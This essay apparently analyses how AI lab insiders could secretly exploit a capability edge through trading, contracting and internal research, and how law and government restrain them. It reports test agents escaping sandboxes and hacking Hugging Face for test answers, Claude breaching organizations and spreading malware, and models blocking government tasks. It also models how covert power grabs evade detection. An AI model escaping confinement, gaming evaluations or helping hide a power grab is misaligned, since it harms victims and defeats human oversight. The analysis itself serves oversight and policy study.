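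Products also keep some of their value after the lead ends. A trading edge stops making money once rivals find the same pattern, whereas ChatGPT kept growing after other models caught up with GPT-4. But this depends on publicity, which a secret project has to avoid.

Contract work seems better suited to secrecy, because a client who orders a program or a translation cares mostly about the result. If the model can do the jobs, 17,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of about 357,000 full-time employees. Accenture, one of the largest IT services companies, took in about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year with about 780,000 employees, or roughly $90,000 each. As a first estimate, the chips would earn $32 billion a year at that rate.

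No new firm could sell that much work quickly. It would need to become almost half the size of Accenture without Accenture's clients or its decades of references, and large clients investigate their suppliers. It would also compete with public models, which a client's own staff can use for most office tasks, so clients would pay a premium only for work those models can't do well enough. The hidden model's income therefore depends on how far ahead it is, and the price of its work falls each time someone releases a better public model. Earning a few hundred million dollars in the first year seems possible, but earning tens of billions would require a sales effort much like the one the labs already run openly.

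### When an edge is worth more unsold

Abramovitch argues that financial pressure will probably lead AI labs to keep their best models in-house and use them in trading, drug development and other lucrative industries, either alone or with partners. In May 2026 he thought investors would fund perhaps one more round of losses. He argues that labs cannot cut costs without falling behind, and cannot raise prices much because customers can switch easily and open models catch up within 6 to 12 months.

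His main reason is that an edge loses value as more firms get it. He claims that its total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms that hold it, so a second holder would halve the total and take part of what remains. A lab that keeps the edge also avoids sharing the gains with a customer.

The square-root law shows how this can happen. *Co-impact* (2018) found that when several traders buy the same stock at once, the effect on the price depends on the combined size of their orders. In the earlier example, one firm made about $830,000 by buying $250 million of stock. If a second firm makes the same prediction and also buys $250 million, the price rises by 1.4% and the two make only about $290,000 between them. If a third firm does the same, all three lose money. They could avoid this by placing smaller orders, but each would have to know about the others. McCombs School of Business'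 *Keeping Humans in the Loop* predicts a similar effect from public AI, because dozens of funds using the same few models and reading the same news will converge on the same positions.

So Abramovitch's argument is broadly right about trading but weaker for most other uses of AI. A hospital that uses a model to write up patients' notes doesn't make the model less useful to an insurance company or a school. The lab can charge all of them, and it doesn't need expertise in running hospitals. Secrecy is most profitable when one user can exhaust the opportunity. Most demand for AI seems to come from uses that can benefit many customers at the same time, which favors selling and is why the markets for software and services are so much larger than the trading industry.

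The evidence that labs have already made the switch is thin. Abramovitch mentions rumors that Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no public product, trades internally. He also points to Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which might help it discover drugs. Drug discovery is an odd example of secrecy, because patenting a drug requires disclosing it, and clinical trials delay most of the income for years. Meanwhile, the labs are trying to sell to trading firms. 钛媒体's *千亿美元级对冲基金入局AI*, a Chinese news item, reports that Anthropic was working with the hedge fund Millennium on an AI risk analyst in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) describes both labs competing for Wall Street's technology budgets.

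Some people doubt that the labs will keep much profit even if they build AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They argue that once AI does the research, the leading labs will all end up with equally good models, because they use similar chips and data. Competition would then push prices down to cost, as it does for many essential goods. If so, a lab has good reason to exploit its best model privately while it still can. But the secret income would soon end, because rivals would catch up, and the lab would have given up its customers in the meantime.

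So far, selling AI has brought in sums that would be hard to match by keeping it secret. Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $47 billion by June 2026, more than Jane Street's revenue for all of 2025. Jane Street keeps a far larger share of its revenue as profit, because Anthropic spends so much on compute. Investors have also provided large sums, and Abramovitch himself thinks OpenAI or Anthropic could perhaps raise $250 billion to $500 billion in one more round. That is more than his estimate of the entire trading industry's annual revenue.

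Investors also pay a large multiple for growth they can see. Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion was about 20 times its annualized revenue. A dollar of hidden trading profit would be worth only about a dollar to shareholders, because investors could not price it into the shares.

A lab could run a secret trading or contracting business on some of its chips and keep selling its models with the rest. OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt works out to roughly $190 million a year for 17,000 H100-equivalents. If the secret business could make $1 billion with those chips, it would earn about five times as much per chip as the rest of the company while barely affecting sales. Hiding the best model altogether would be much riskier. According to Big Technology, it would probably destroy the lab's API revenue, and Altman has disavowed the idea. Hiding the model would make more sense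 if the lead were long, the model could do whole jobs without help, and the lab already had enough cash to pay for its compute.

### Who would get the money

Jane Street shows how a trading operation can enrich the people inside it. It has taken no outside capital, and it paid its 3,500 employees $9.38 billion in 2025, an average of $2.68 million each, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). But if an AI lab with outside shareholders trades with its own money, the profits belong to the company, and its executives can spend them only for the company's purposes. They could spend the money on compute, acquisitions or lobbying, which might be enough for someone who wants influence more than personal wealth. To take the money for themselves, they would need either accounts that nobody checked or a board that approved very large bonuses.

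A few insiders could instead use the model to trade for themselves. They would keep the gains, but they would have to start with their own savings and would risk prosecution for market abuse or for misusing the company's property. They would also need a long time to reach sums that could buy political power, even if they started with $10 million and earned extraordinary returns. Senior people at a leading lab usually have an easier way to get rich, since they own shares in it. An early employee whose stake rose as much as Jane Street's did between 2024 and 2026 would have beaten Medallion's average return many times over.

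## Can an AI advantage be used widely and stay secret?

Using a private AI capability edge to gain power creates evidence of the edge. For example, every trade a secret trading business makes involves an exchange, a broker and somebody on the other side. A company can stay hidden if it leaves its edge unused, but then it gains no power. Insiders who want both power and secrecy therefore need to know how much they can do before somebody works out what is happening.

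### What gives an edge away

Unusual profits are hard to hide because auditors, banks and tax authorities see them, but outsiders can easily mistake their cause. People in finance knew for decades that Renaissance's Medallion fund had an extraordinary edge. They credited its mathematicians and data, and still couldn't copy it. A lab trading with a secret model might pass for another well-run fund, at least until its profits became too large for that to be plausible.

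A product that is better than any known model could produce is more revealing, since customers and rivals can give the same job to public models and see them fail. The seller could claim that human experts did the work. Clients might believe that of a small firm, but not if its 50 employees delivered as much work as Accenture.

Outsiders would have trouble detecting secret AI use from a company's chips and electricity use. Satellite photos can show a data center but not what its chips are computing. The small private cluster in the earlier examples would need only 1% of the power capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post about AI companies hiding very rapid progress, discusses whether outsiders could notice that a company has far more chips than its public models need. That would be very hard, because they would have to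 know how much computation each model takes and how much people use it. Large internal use is also normal by now, judging by the leaked letter about Anthropic that Patel cites.

Employees talk, as the two dozen people who described unreleased models to Mills did. Anyone harmed by a hidden use, such as the owner of a hacked server, also has a reason to investigate.

### How fast secrecy wears out

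Suppose each use of the edge has a chance p of exposing it, independent of all the other uses. The chance that it is still secret after n uses is

(1 − p)^n

If each use has a probability p = 1% of exposing the advantage, the chance that it stays secret is about 90% after ten uses and about 50% after 70. As a rule of thumb, the chance falls to 50% after about 0.7/p uses, so cutting p to a tenth allows roughly ten times as many uses for the same overall risk.

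Widespread use therefore requires each use to carry very little risk of exposing the secret. The trading example in the previous section needed 12,000 trades a year to make $10 billion. To have an even chance of staying secret for one year, each trade would need a risk of exposure below 1 in 17,000. A single anonymous trade may be that safe, but a break-in or an approach to a politician is very unlikely to be.

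Real exposures are not independent, and this can help or hurt the insiders. The uses might share a feature that makes them all safe or all risky. If there is a 50% chance that p is zero and a 50% chance that it is 2%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of staying secret through 500 uses is about 50%, compared with less than 1% in the simple model. A long run without exposure would suggest that the method was safe.

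On the other hand, clues add up. An investigator may dismiss one strange event as luck, but after seeing ten may recognize a pattern and go back over the earlier ones. If the risk of detection starts at 1% and grows by one percentage point with every use, the chance of having been detected reaches about 50% after 11 uses. Uses that share an account, a server or a bank can also be discovered together.

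Observers can also see the evidence and explain it away. They usually look for a cause they already know, so p depends partly on what they think is possible. This happened several times in 2026, when AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. Neither company intended the attacks, but they are the best available evidence of how outsiders react when someone uses an unreleased model against them.

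### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the AI agents got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July and attributes most of the activity to a research model that only a few of its staff used and that it did not intend to release.

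Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack before OpenAI noticed it, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to its agents, because they were by then breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that someone had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed.

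Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which OpenAI staff traced to agents moving through the company's network using an improvised message board. They decided to let the test continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. Suspicious activity was easy to dismiss during a hacking test because the agents were supposed to be hacking.

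Hugging Face also explained the attack in terms of the kinds of model it already knew about. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that they ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, and did not mention a possible unreleased model. So Hugging Face uncovered the attack within days without discovering the capability edge behind it.

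Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without being told. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, based partly on logs it had recovered from a server the agents used as a base. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If insiders had been behind the attack, they would not have telephoned Hugging Face, but the FBI could have used the server name to trace them.

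In the model, it makes more sense to count the whole break-in as a single use with a high risk of exposure than to count each action as a separate use. If every action had carried a 1% risk, the attack would almost certainly have come to light within the first 500 actions.

Commercial models refused to analyze the attack because the material looked malicious, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. With it, the investigation took hours instead of the usual days. Investigators therefore don't need a model as good as the attacker's. As public models improve, each hidden use should become riskier, unless hidden models get better at avoiding detection just as quickly.

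### The victims who noticed nothing

The other cases favor concealment. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations since April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In one intrusion, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The library's security system removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

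Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

In a similar case in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance program, on 19 June. OpenAI staff had documented this by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but the company didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency took another day and a half to see the email. It had gone almost 12 weeks without knowing about the breach, and learned of it only because OpenAI told it.

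Of these four victims (Hugging Face, the Australian agency and the two organizations that Anthropic reached), only one detected the attack on its own. If every break-in carried that 25% risk of detection, exposure would be more likely than not by the third. But four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they are not a fair sample. We know about the three break-ins that the victims missed only because the AI companies searched their own records and published what they found. A break-in that neither the victim nor the AI company noticed would not be on the list.

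These cases also differ from a deliberate power grab. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, so a model told to be discreet might be harder to detect. Insiders who controlled the company's records could also block the kind of search that exposed most of these cases. But the agents were only trying to get test answers or some statistics, which their victims could lose without noticing. An organization is much more likely to notice that its money is gone or that somebody else is giving orders to its staff.

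### Which secret matters

A company can try to hide that a model exists, how good it is, or what people are doing with it. At Hugging Face, the use was discovered while the model stayed unknown. Anthropic's handling of Mythos was almost the reverse.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a version of Mythos that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, but declined to offer it to the public. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The Next Web (2026) reported twelve named launch partners. The public knew about the model and roughly what it could do, but Anthropic and its partners still had an edge over everyone else.

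Anthropic could in principle have kept Mythos secret, found the flaws itself and reported them without saying how. But if one AI company had suddenly sent out many excellent reports, people would have become suspicious, and the partners would have had less reason to cooperate. Using the model widely was much easier in the open, but it also let competitors learn what was possible and governments learn what to ask for. Amodei conceded that more powerful models would come from Anthropic and others, so restricting access would only help for a while.

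Glasswing did not reveal how Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos, and secrecy about that use is what matters for most ways of turning an AI advantage into power.

| What the company wants | Hide that the model exists? | Hide how good it is? | Hide what it is used for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from selling AI | no, buyers have to know | no, quality attracts buyers | no |
| Revenue from trading | no | useful, since wary traders quote worse prices | yes, for each trade until it is complete |
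| Market dominance | no | useful while preparing products | only before launch |
| Political influence | no | no, a known strength helps in bargaining | only for covert methods, such as disguised propaganda |
| Control of a state | no | useful, because it delays a response | yes, until nobody can reverse the result |

Hiding a model's existence is rarely necessary. By the end of 2026 it would also have achieved little, because newspaper readers already knew that the leading labs had much stronger models than they sold. Hiding how strong the model is mainly gives the company more time before rivals and officials become alarmed. A company that wants to use the model to threaten someone has to reveal at least some of its strength, because the target won't give in to a capability it doesn't know about.

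The most dangerous ways of converting an AI advantage into power depend on hiding their purpose, which gets harder as the operation grows. A plan to take over a state might stay hidden while it exists only as documents on a server, but it has to come into the open once thousands of officials must obey new orders. The insiders therefore need secrecy only until their opponents can no longer stop them, so detecting the plan early, even without certainty, is far more valuable than being certain of it later.

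### Research behind closed doors

AI research is the main exception to the trade-off between use and secrecy. A company can use its best model for research thousands of times a day without selling to, trading with or harming anyone outside the company. The resulting code and experiments stay on its own servers, and the electricity use looks like ordinary training. Each use can also strengthen the company's advantage, whereas a trade or a break-in risks revealing it.

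*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company might hide even a very rapid acceleration of this kind, a scenario the paper calls "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". The company might keep it secret for fear that its government would shut it down or take it over, that rivals would race harder, or that a foreign state would steal the model. AI workers should be better than people at keeping secrets, because they can't go home and the company can record everything they do and erase their memories. A handful of human researchers might direct thousands of them, so few people would need to know.

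The post's guess is that this would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and it cites the $54 billion Gorgon gas project as an example of private companies financing a project on that scale. The company could also keep selling weaker models to the public to help pay for it. That seems easier now than in 2025 because Anthropic's sales have grown so much, although most of that money is already needed for compute.

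A skeptical commenter argued that cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, so competition reduces the value of a little extra intelligence, and that the evidence up to then favored companies that worked in the open. The commenter added that if only one or two companies could achieve such an acceleration, governments would know whom to watch. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside, because faster research makes each release a bigger jump.

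Later events support parts of both positions. The post assumed that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, and Mills's sources say this had changed by the autumn of 2026. But Mills was able to report the gap, which suggests that a lab can't easily hide a large one from the public, even if the details stay private.

The attack on Hugging Face also weakens the claim that AI workers are easy to confine. OpenAI was using its research model only for internal work, but in July it could not keep the agents inside its own systems, and they left traces on another company's servers. Restricting a model to internal work therefore keeps its use secret only if the company can also confine the model.

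A company that keeps its research secret must still use the results outside the company to gain any power, which again risks exposure. The overall risk might be lower by then, because a much stronger model could need fewer uses to get the same result. If each use carries a 1% risk of exposure, a plan that takes 200 uses has about a 13% chance of staying secret, while a plan that takes ten has a 90% chance.

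## What do law, contracts and governments stop an AI company from doing?

Exposure hurts insiders only if somebody can then make them stop. Cloud suppliers can cut off an AI company's compute. Shareholders can enforce directors' duties, and business partners can enforce contracts. Regulators can investigate and fine the company. The executive branch decides what the government buys and what companies may export, and it commands the police. These legal powers work at very different speeds. In 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market in an evening, while a big antitrust case lasts about five years.

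### Shareholders and partners

Company law is fairly strict about insiders who use company assets for their own gain. An executive who secretly used an unreleased model to trade on a personal account would breach the duty of loyalty, and the company could sue for the profits.

The law is much less restrictive when the company itself gains the power. Courts rarely second-guess directors' honest business decisions, so a board that approves secret trading, an acquisition or a lobbying campaign is usually safe. Shareholders also can't sue over a decision they don't know about. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, which if anything gives them more discretion.

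A business partner can have stronger rights if it bargained for them, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Under their original arrangement, Microsoft's license did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore have withheld its technology from its largest investor just as that technology became most valuable.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote these terms twice. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's license would cover models built after such a declaration. The companies said in February 2026 that the terms had not changed, but in April Microsoft (2026) announced changes to many of them.

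| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
| Is the license exclusive? | yes, until AGI | no |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, except to US national security customers | on any cloud, though products normally reach Microsoft's first |
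| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

Willison (2026) took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. That is probably right about the payments and the exclusivity, since neither depends on AGI any longer.

It is less clear what happened to Microsoft's rights over secret models. The October terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research, explicitly including models intended only for internal use, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could not deny Microsoft a claim to a model by keeping it in house. But Microsoft would lose that claim once the panel verified AGI, when an internal model would matter most. Microsoft did not mention research rights or the panel in its April announcement, so outsiders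 can't tell whether this provision survives.

Anthropic has more freedom here. BCLP notes that Anthropic has not given Amazon rights to its technology comparable to those Microsoft has to OpenAI's, and that Amazon mainly distributes Claude to its own cloud customers.

Even a partner with a right to see secret models can't be relied on to protect the public. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, so it had good reason to want OpenAI to succeed. It might also use its rights to get the model for itself. OpenAI's insiders would then have to share their edge with one more company, but everyone else would be no better off.

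### Trading, monopoly and consumer protection

General business law permits most ways of making money from a private model. American law prohibits traders from manipulating prices or using confidential information in breach of a duty. Predicting prices better than everyone else from public information is legal, however good the AI. A lab could usually trade legally on its own research, but it would probably break the law if it traded on what customers typed into its chatbot.

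Employees face more risk. An engineer who knows that an unreleased model will ruin several software companies, and bets against their shares, could be liable for insider trading. In 2024 a California jury found a biotech executive liable for insider trading in a similar case. He had learned that a larger company was about to buy his employer, and bought options in a comparable firm whose shares were likely to rise on the news.

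Antitrust law also allows a company to dominate a market by having the best product. US law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting rivals out, for example through exclusive contracts, but rarely makes it sell to a competitor. A lab that kept its best model for its own products would therefore be hard to challenge in the United States, though European law is somewhat stricter. Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge decided on remedies in September 2025.

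Consumer protection law is more useful for finding out what is happening. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand internal documents without waiting for a new AI law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. By early December, no penalty had been publicly reported. The investigation began after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed serious incidents, and the FTC would have less reason to investigate a company that disclosed nothing.

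### What AI laws require for internal models

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how these laws treat models that a company uses only in house. Such models often have fewer safeguards than released ones. Companies commonly give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request, and may let these models change code or start training runs.

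California's rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The final text of New York's RAISE Act is in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
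| Start | duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Does it cover internal use? | probably, if the use is in the EU | yes, for large developers | yes, for large developers with some activity in New York |
| What officials receive about internal models | mainly a high-level safety framework | a summary of catastrophic risks every three months | the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | varies with the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
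| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU Act covers internal models indirectly. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, which seems to leave out a secret one. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and an explanatory passage says that a developer who builds its model into such a system should count as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that connecting a model to a company's tools and data would usually be enough. Nobody had tested this reading when they wrote in January 2026, and it may not apply if the company uses the model only in the United States. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think using AI to develop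 commercial models would not qualify.

Laws in California and New York explicitly mention internal use of AI models. A developer counts as large if it trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" in house, a term neither state defines. They also send officials confidential summaries of their own risk assessments, but not the underlying test results, and officials have no independent way to check the summaries. By contrast, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, where they have live access to monitoring data.

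A secretive lab might not have to send these summaries. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no public product, so it may earn too little to count as large.

These laws are mainly about accidents, terrorists and runaway AI, and their definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of what insiders might do with a private edge. In both California and New York, the risk must involve a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If executives closely directed the model while it hacked a rival or defrauded a bank, that last category would not apply. The executives' actions would still fall under ordinary criminal law, but the company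 would not have to report the risk to either state in its quarterly summary.

The fines in California and New York are also tiny for companies of this size. At Anthropic's annualized revenue of $47 billion in June, $1 million was about 11 minutes of sales. The European maximum is a more serious deterrent. It would be about $390 million for OpenAI, which took in $13 billion in 2025.

SB 53's whistleblower rules may do more to limit insiders than its fines, because most outsiders can't see a hidden use of AI. The rules protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to state or federal authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, and reports that accuse an executive don't go to that executive. But SB 53's protections cover only staff whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who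 noticed strange trading would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts. Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

New York requires large developers to register, so officials will know whom to question, but they won't learn from the registration what models a company has or how good those models are. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular, because regulators often need inside information to establish that they have the authority to demand it.

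### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The US government has acted faster through its powers over purchasing and exports, and Anthropic was the main target in 2026. The dispute began because Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The Department of War also labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

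The department relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology if somebody might sabotage or manipulate it. The agency's head must find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The agency can then refuse to buy from the supplier and stop its own contractors from using the supplier for government work. It normally has to give notice first, but can act immediately in urgent cases.

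Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But the 2018 law sends challenges to this kind of exclusion straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, where two of three judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). They concluded that the department could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed, because restrictions Anthropic builds into it had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and because the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. They also found that the department had punished Anthropic for a permitted reason, refusing a contract term, and not for its views on AI regulation.

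On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because that court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

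The department's power to exclude a supplier limits one route from an AI edge to political influence. A supplier gains influence over a government that can't work without its models, and the exclusion let the department reject that dependence before it grew. It did not stop Anthropic from selling to anyone else for other work or from using its best models in house. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might scare off private customers too, but the dispute does not seem to have slowed its growth much.

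### The export order of June 2026

The government's other intervention was much more abrupt. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor, already known software flaws that rival models could also find. It still switched off both models for all customers that day because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

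Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called this an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. But the government let some American companies have Mythos again on 26 June (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department removed the remaining limits on 30 June after a review.

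The order perversely widened Anthropic's private capability edge. By Anthropic's account, it didn't stop the company's American employees from using the two models, so while it was in force, the public lost Fable and many insiders kept it. Export controls were convenient because officials already had them, but a government worried about a private edge would need an order that restricted internal use or required the company to share access.

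### Enforcement and the speed of AI

Governments can act very quickly once they know about a problem and already have the power to act on it. They are much slower when they depend on a company to tell them about it or have to win in court.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Anthropic disables two models after the export order | the same day |
| The government lifts the order | 18 days |
| OpenAI tells Australia about the Medicare breach | 83 days after the break-in |
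| A large developer reports on internal risks in California | every three months |
| An appeals court rules on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | about seven months after Trump's order |
| The US government gets remedies against Google's search monopoly | almost five years after suing |

AI can change a great deal in three months, about the time between Claude's partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis and the full proof. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. Each change looks too small to report, but by March the system is very different from the one the company assessed. California also lets a developer choose another "reasonable" reporting schedule, while in New York officials have to agree to any change.

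Stricter reporting deadlines might not have shortened the delay after the Medicare breach. OpenAI's staff had documented the intrusion by 12 August. Counting from then, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit like California's on 27 August, both well before the company emailed the Australian agency. But California's law, SB 53, probably doesn't cover breaking into a statistics portal, because it defines a critical safety incident as, roughly, one involving death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a dangerous way. Reports under that law go to California officials anyway. A deadline also doesn't limit how long a company takes to notice an incident. The break-in happened on 19 June, so noticing it could have taken up most of the delay.

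Insiders planning to take over a state would worry about the government's fastest response, because an urgent order could stop them long before any trial. The danger is that officials would learn about the plan too late to issue such an order.

### When the enforcers need the company

A skeptic might object that law fails against a company its enforcers can't do without. If the police, the army and the banks all run on one lab's AI, they weaken themselves by punishing the lab. A mild version of this happened in June 2026, when parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 because of the government's supply-chain dispute with Anthropic, according to a headline that appeared alongside *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

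The government went ahead anyway, and Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite considering it mistaken. This is evidence that a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can't ignore the state. But it was a fairly easy test of the state's power, because OpenAI and Google had comparable models and the Department of War could switch suppliers. The government would face a much harder decision if one company were far ahead and its AI were the only thing protecting government networks from attack.

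The usual reply is that states can seize data centers and arrest people. Data centers can't be moved, and the executives live in a country whose police can find them. The American government has also taken over an essential industry overnight before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to seize them, but the government had already held the mills for eight weeks.

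When Truman seized the steel mills, his government told the companies' own presidents to keep running them on its behalf because it had nobody to replace them. An AI lab might be even harder to run without its staff. Soldiers can shut down a data center by cutting the power, but they can't make the model work for the government unless people who understand it cooperate. The threat of force is therefore much more credible as a way to stop a company than as a way to take over its services. A government can refuse the company's demands if it can do without the company's AI, but otherwise it may have to negotiate. That is a strong reason to keep a second supplier, even if it is a little worse.

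Nolan lists nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. But seizures and arrests restrain a company only if the government opposes it. A president working with the insiders could use the powers that restrained Anthropic in 2026 against the insiders' rivals. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave the executive wide latitude to decide which suppliers endanger national security. SB 53 would do little to prevent this, because it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it doesn't count harm from the federal government's lawful activities as a catastrophic risk. Judges could still rule against the president and the company, but the federal marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department.

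## How many people would a power grab still need?

Anyone trying to seize power needs other people's cooperation, just as a court needs marshals and managers to carry out its orders against a company. Insiders with a brilliant plan written by AI would still need engineers to keep the model running, people to act on their orders in the physical world, and a population that goes along with the result. All of these people can refuse, but their refusal would matter much less if AI could do their jobs.

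### Why rulers need supporters

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out a general theory of whom a ruler depends on. In their terms, the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition is roughly half the voters in a democracy, but it may be only a few dozen generals and officials in a military dictatorship.

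The size of the coalition affects how a ruler buys support. A ruler with $1 billion to hand out can give 100 supporters $10 million each, but a million supporters only $1,000 each. A ruler with a large coalition therefore does better to spend on things everyone can use, such as roads and courts. Supporters are also more loyal when many other people could take their place. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of a million. If one of them helps a rival into office, who then picks a new coalition of the same size at random, the defector has a 0.1% chance of being in it.

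Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested the theory on data going back to the early nineteenth century. They scored coalition size in five steps from 0 to 1, based on whether the military ran the government and how open and competitive politics was. Leaders with small coalitions tended to stay in office longer, and countries with large ones got more public goods. But Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of these results disappear when the analysis properly accounts for how democratic a country is. The theory also explains why a ruler would like to need fewer supporters, but it doesn't give the minimum number, because the scores rank political systems and don't count people.

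### How coups succeed

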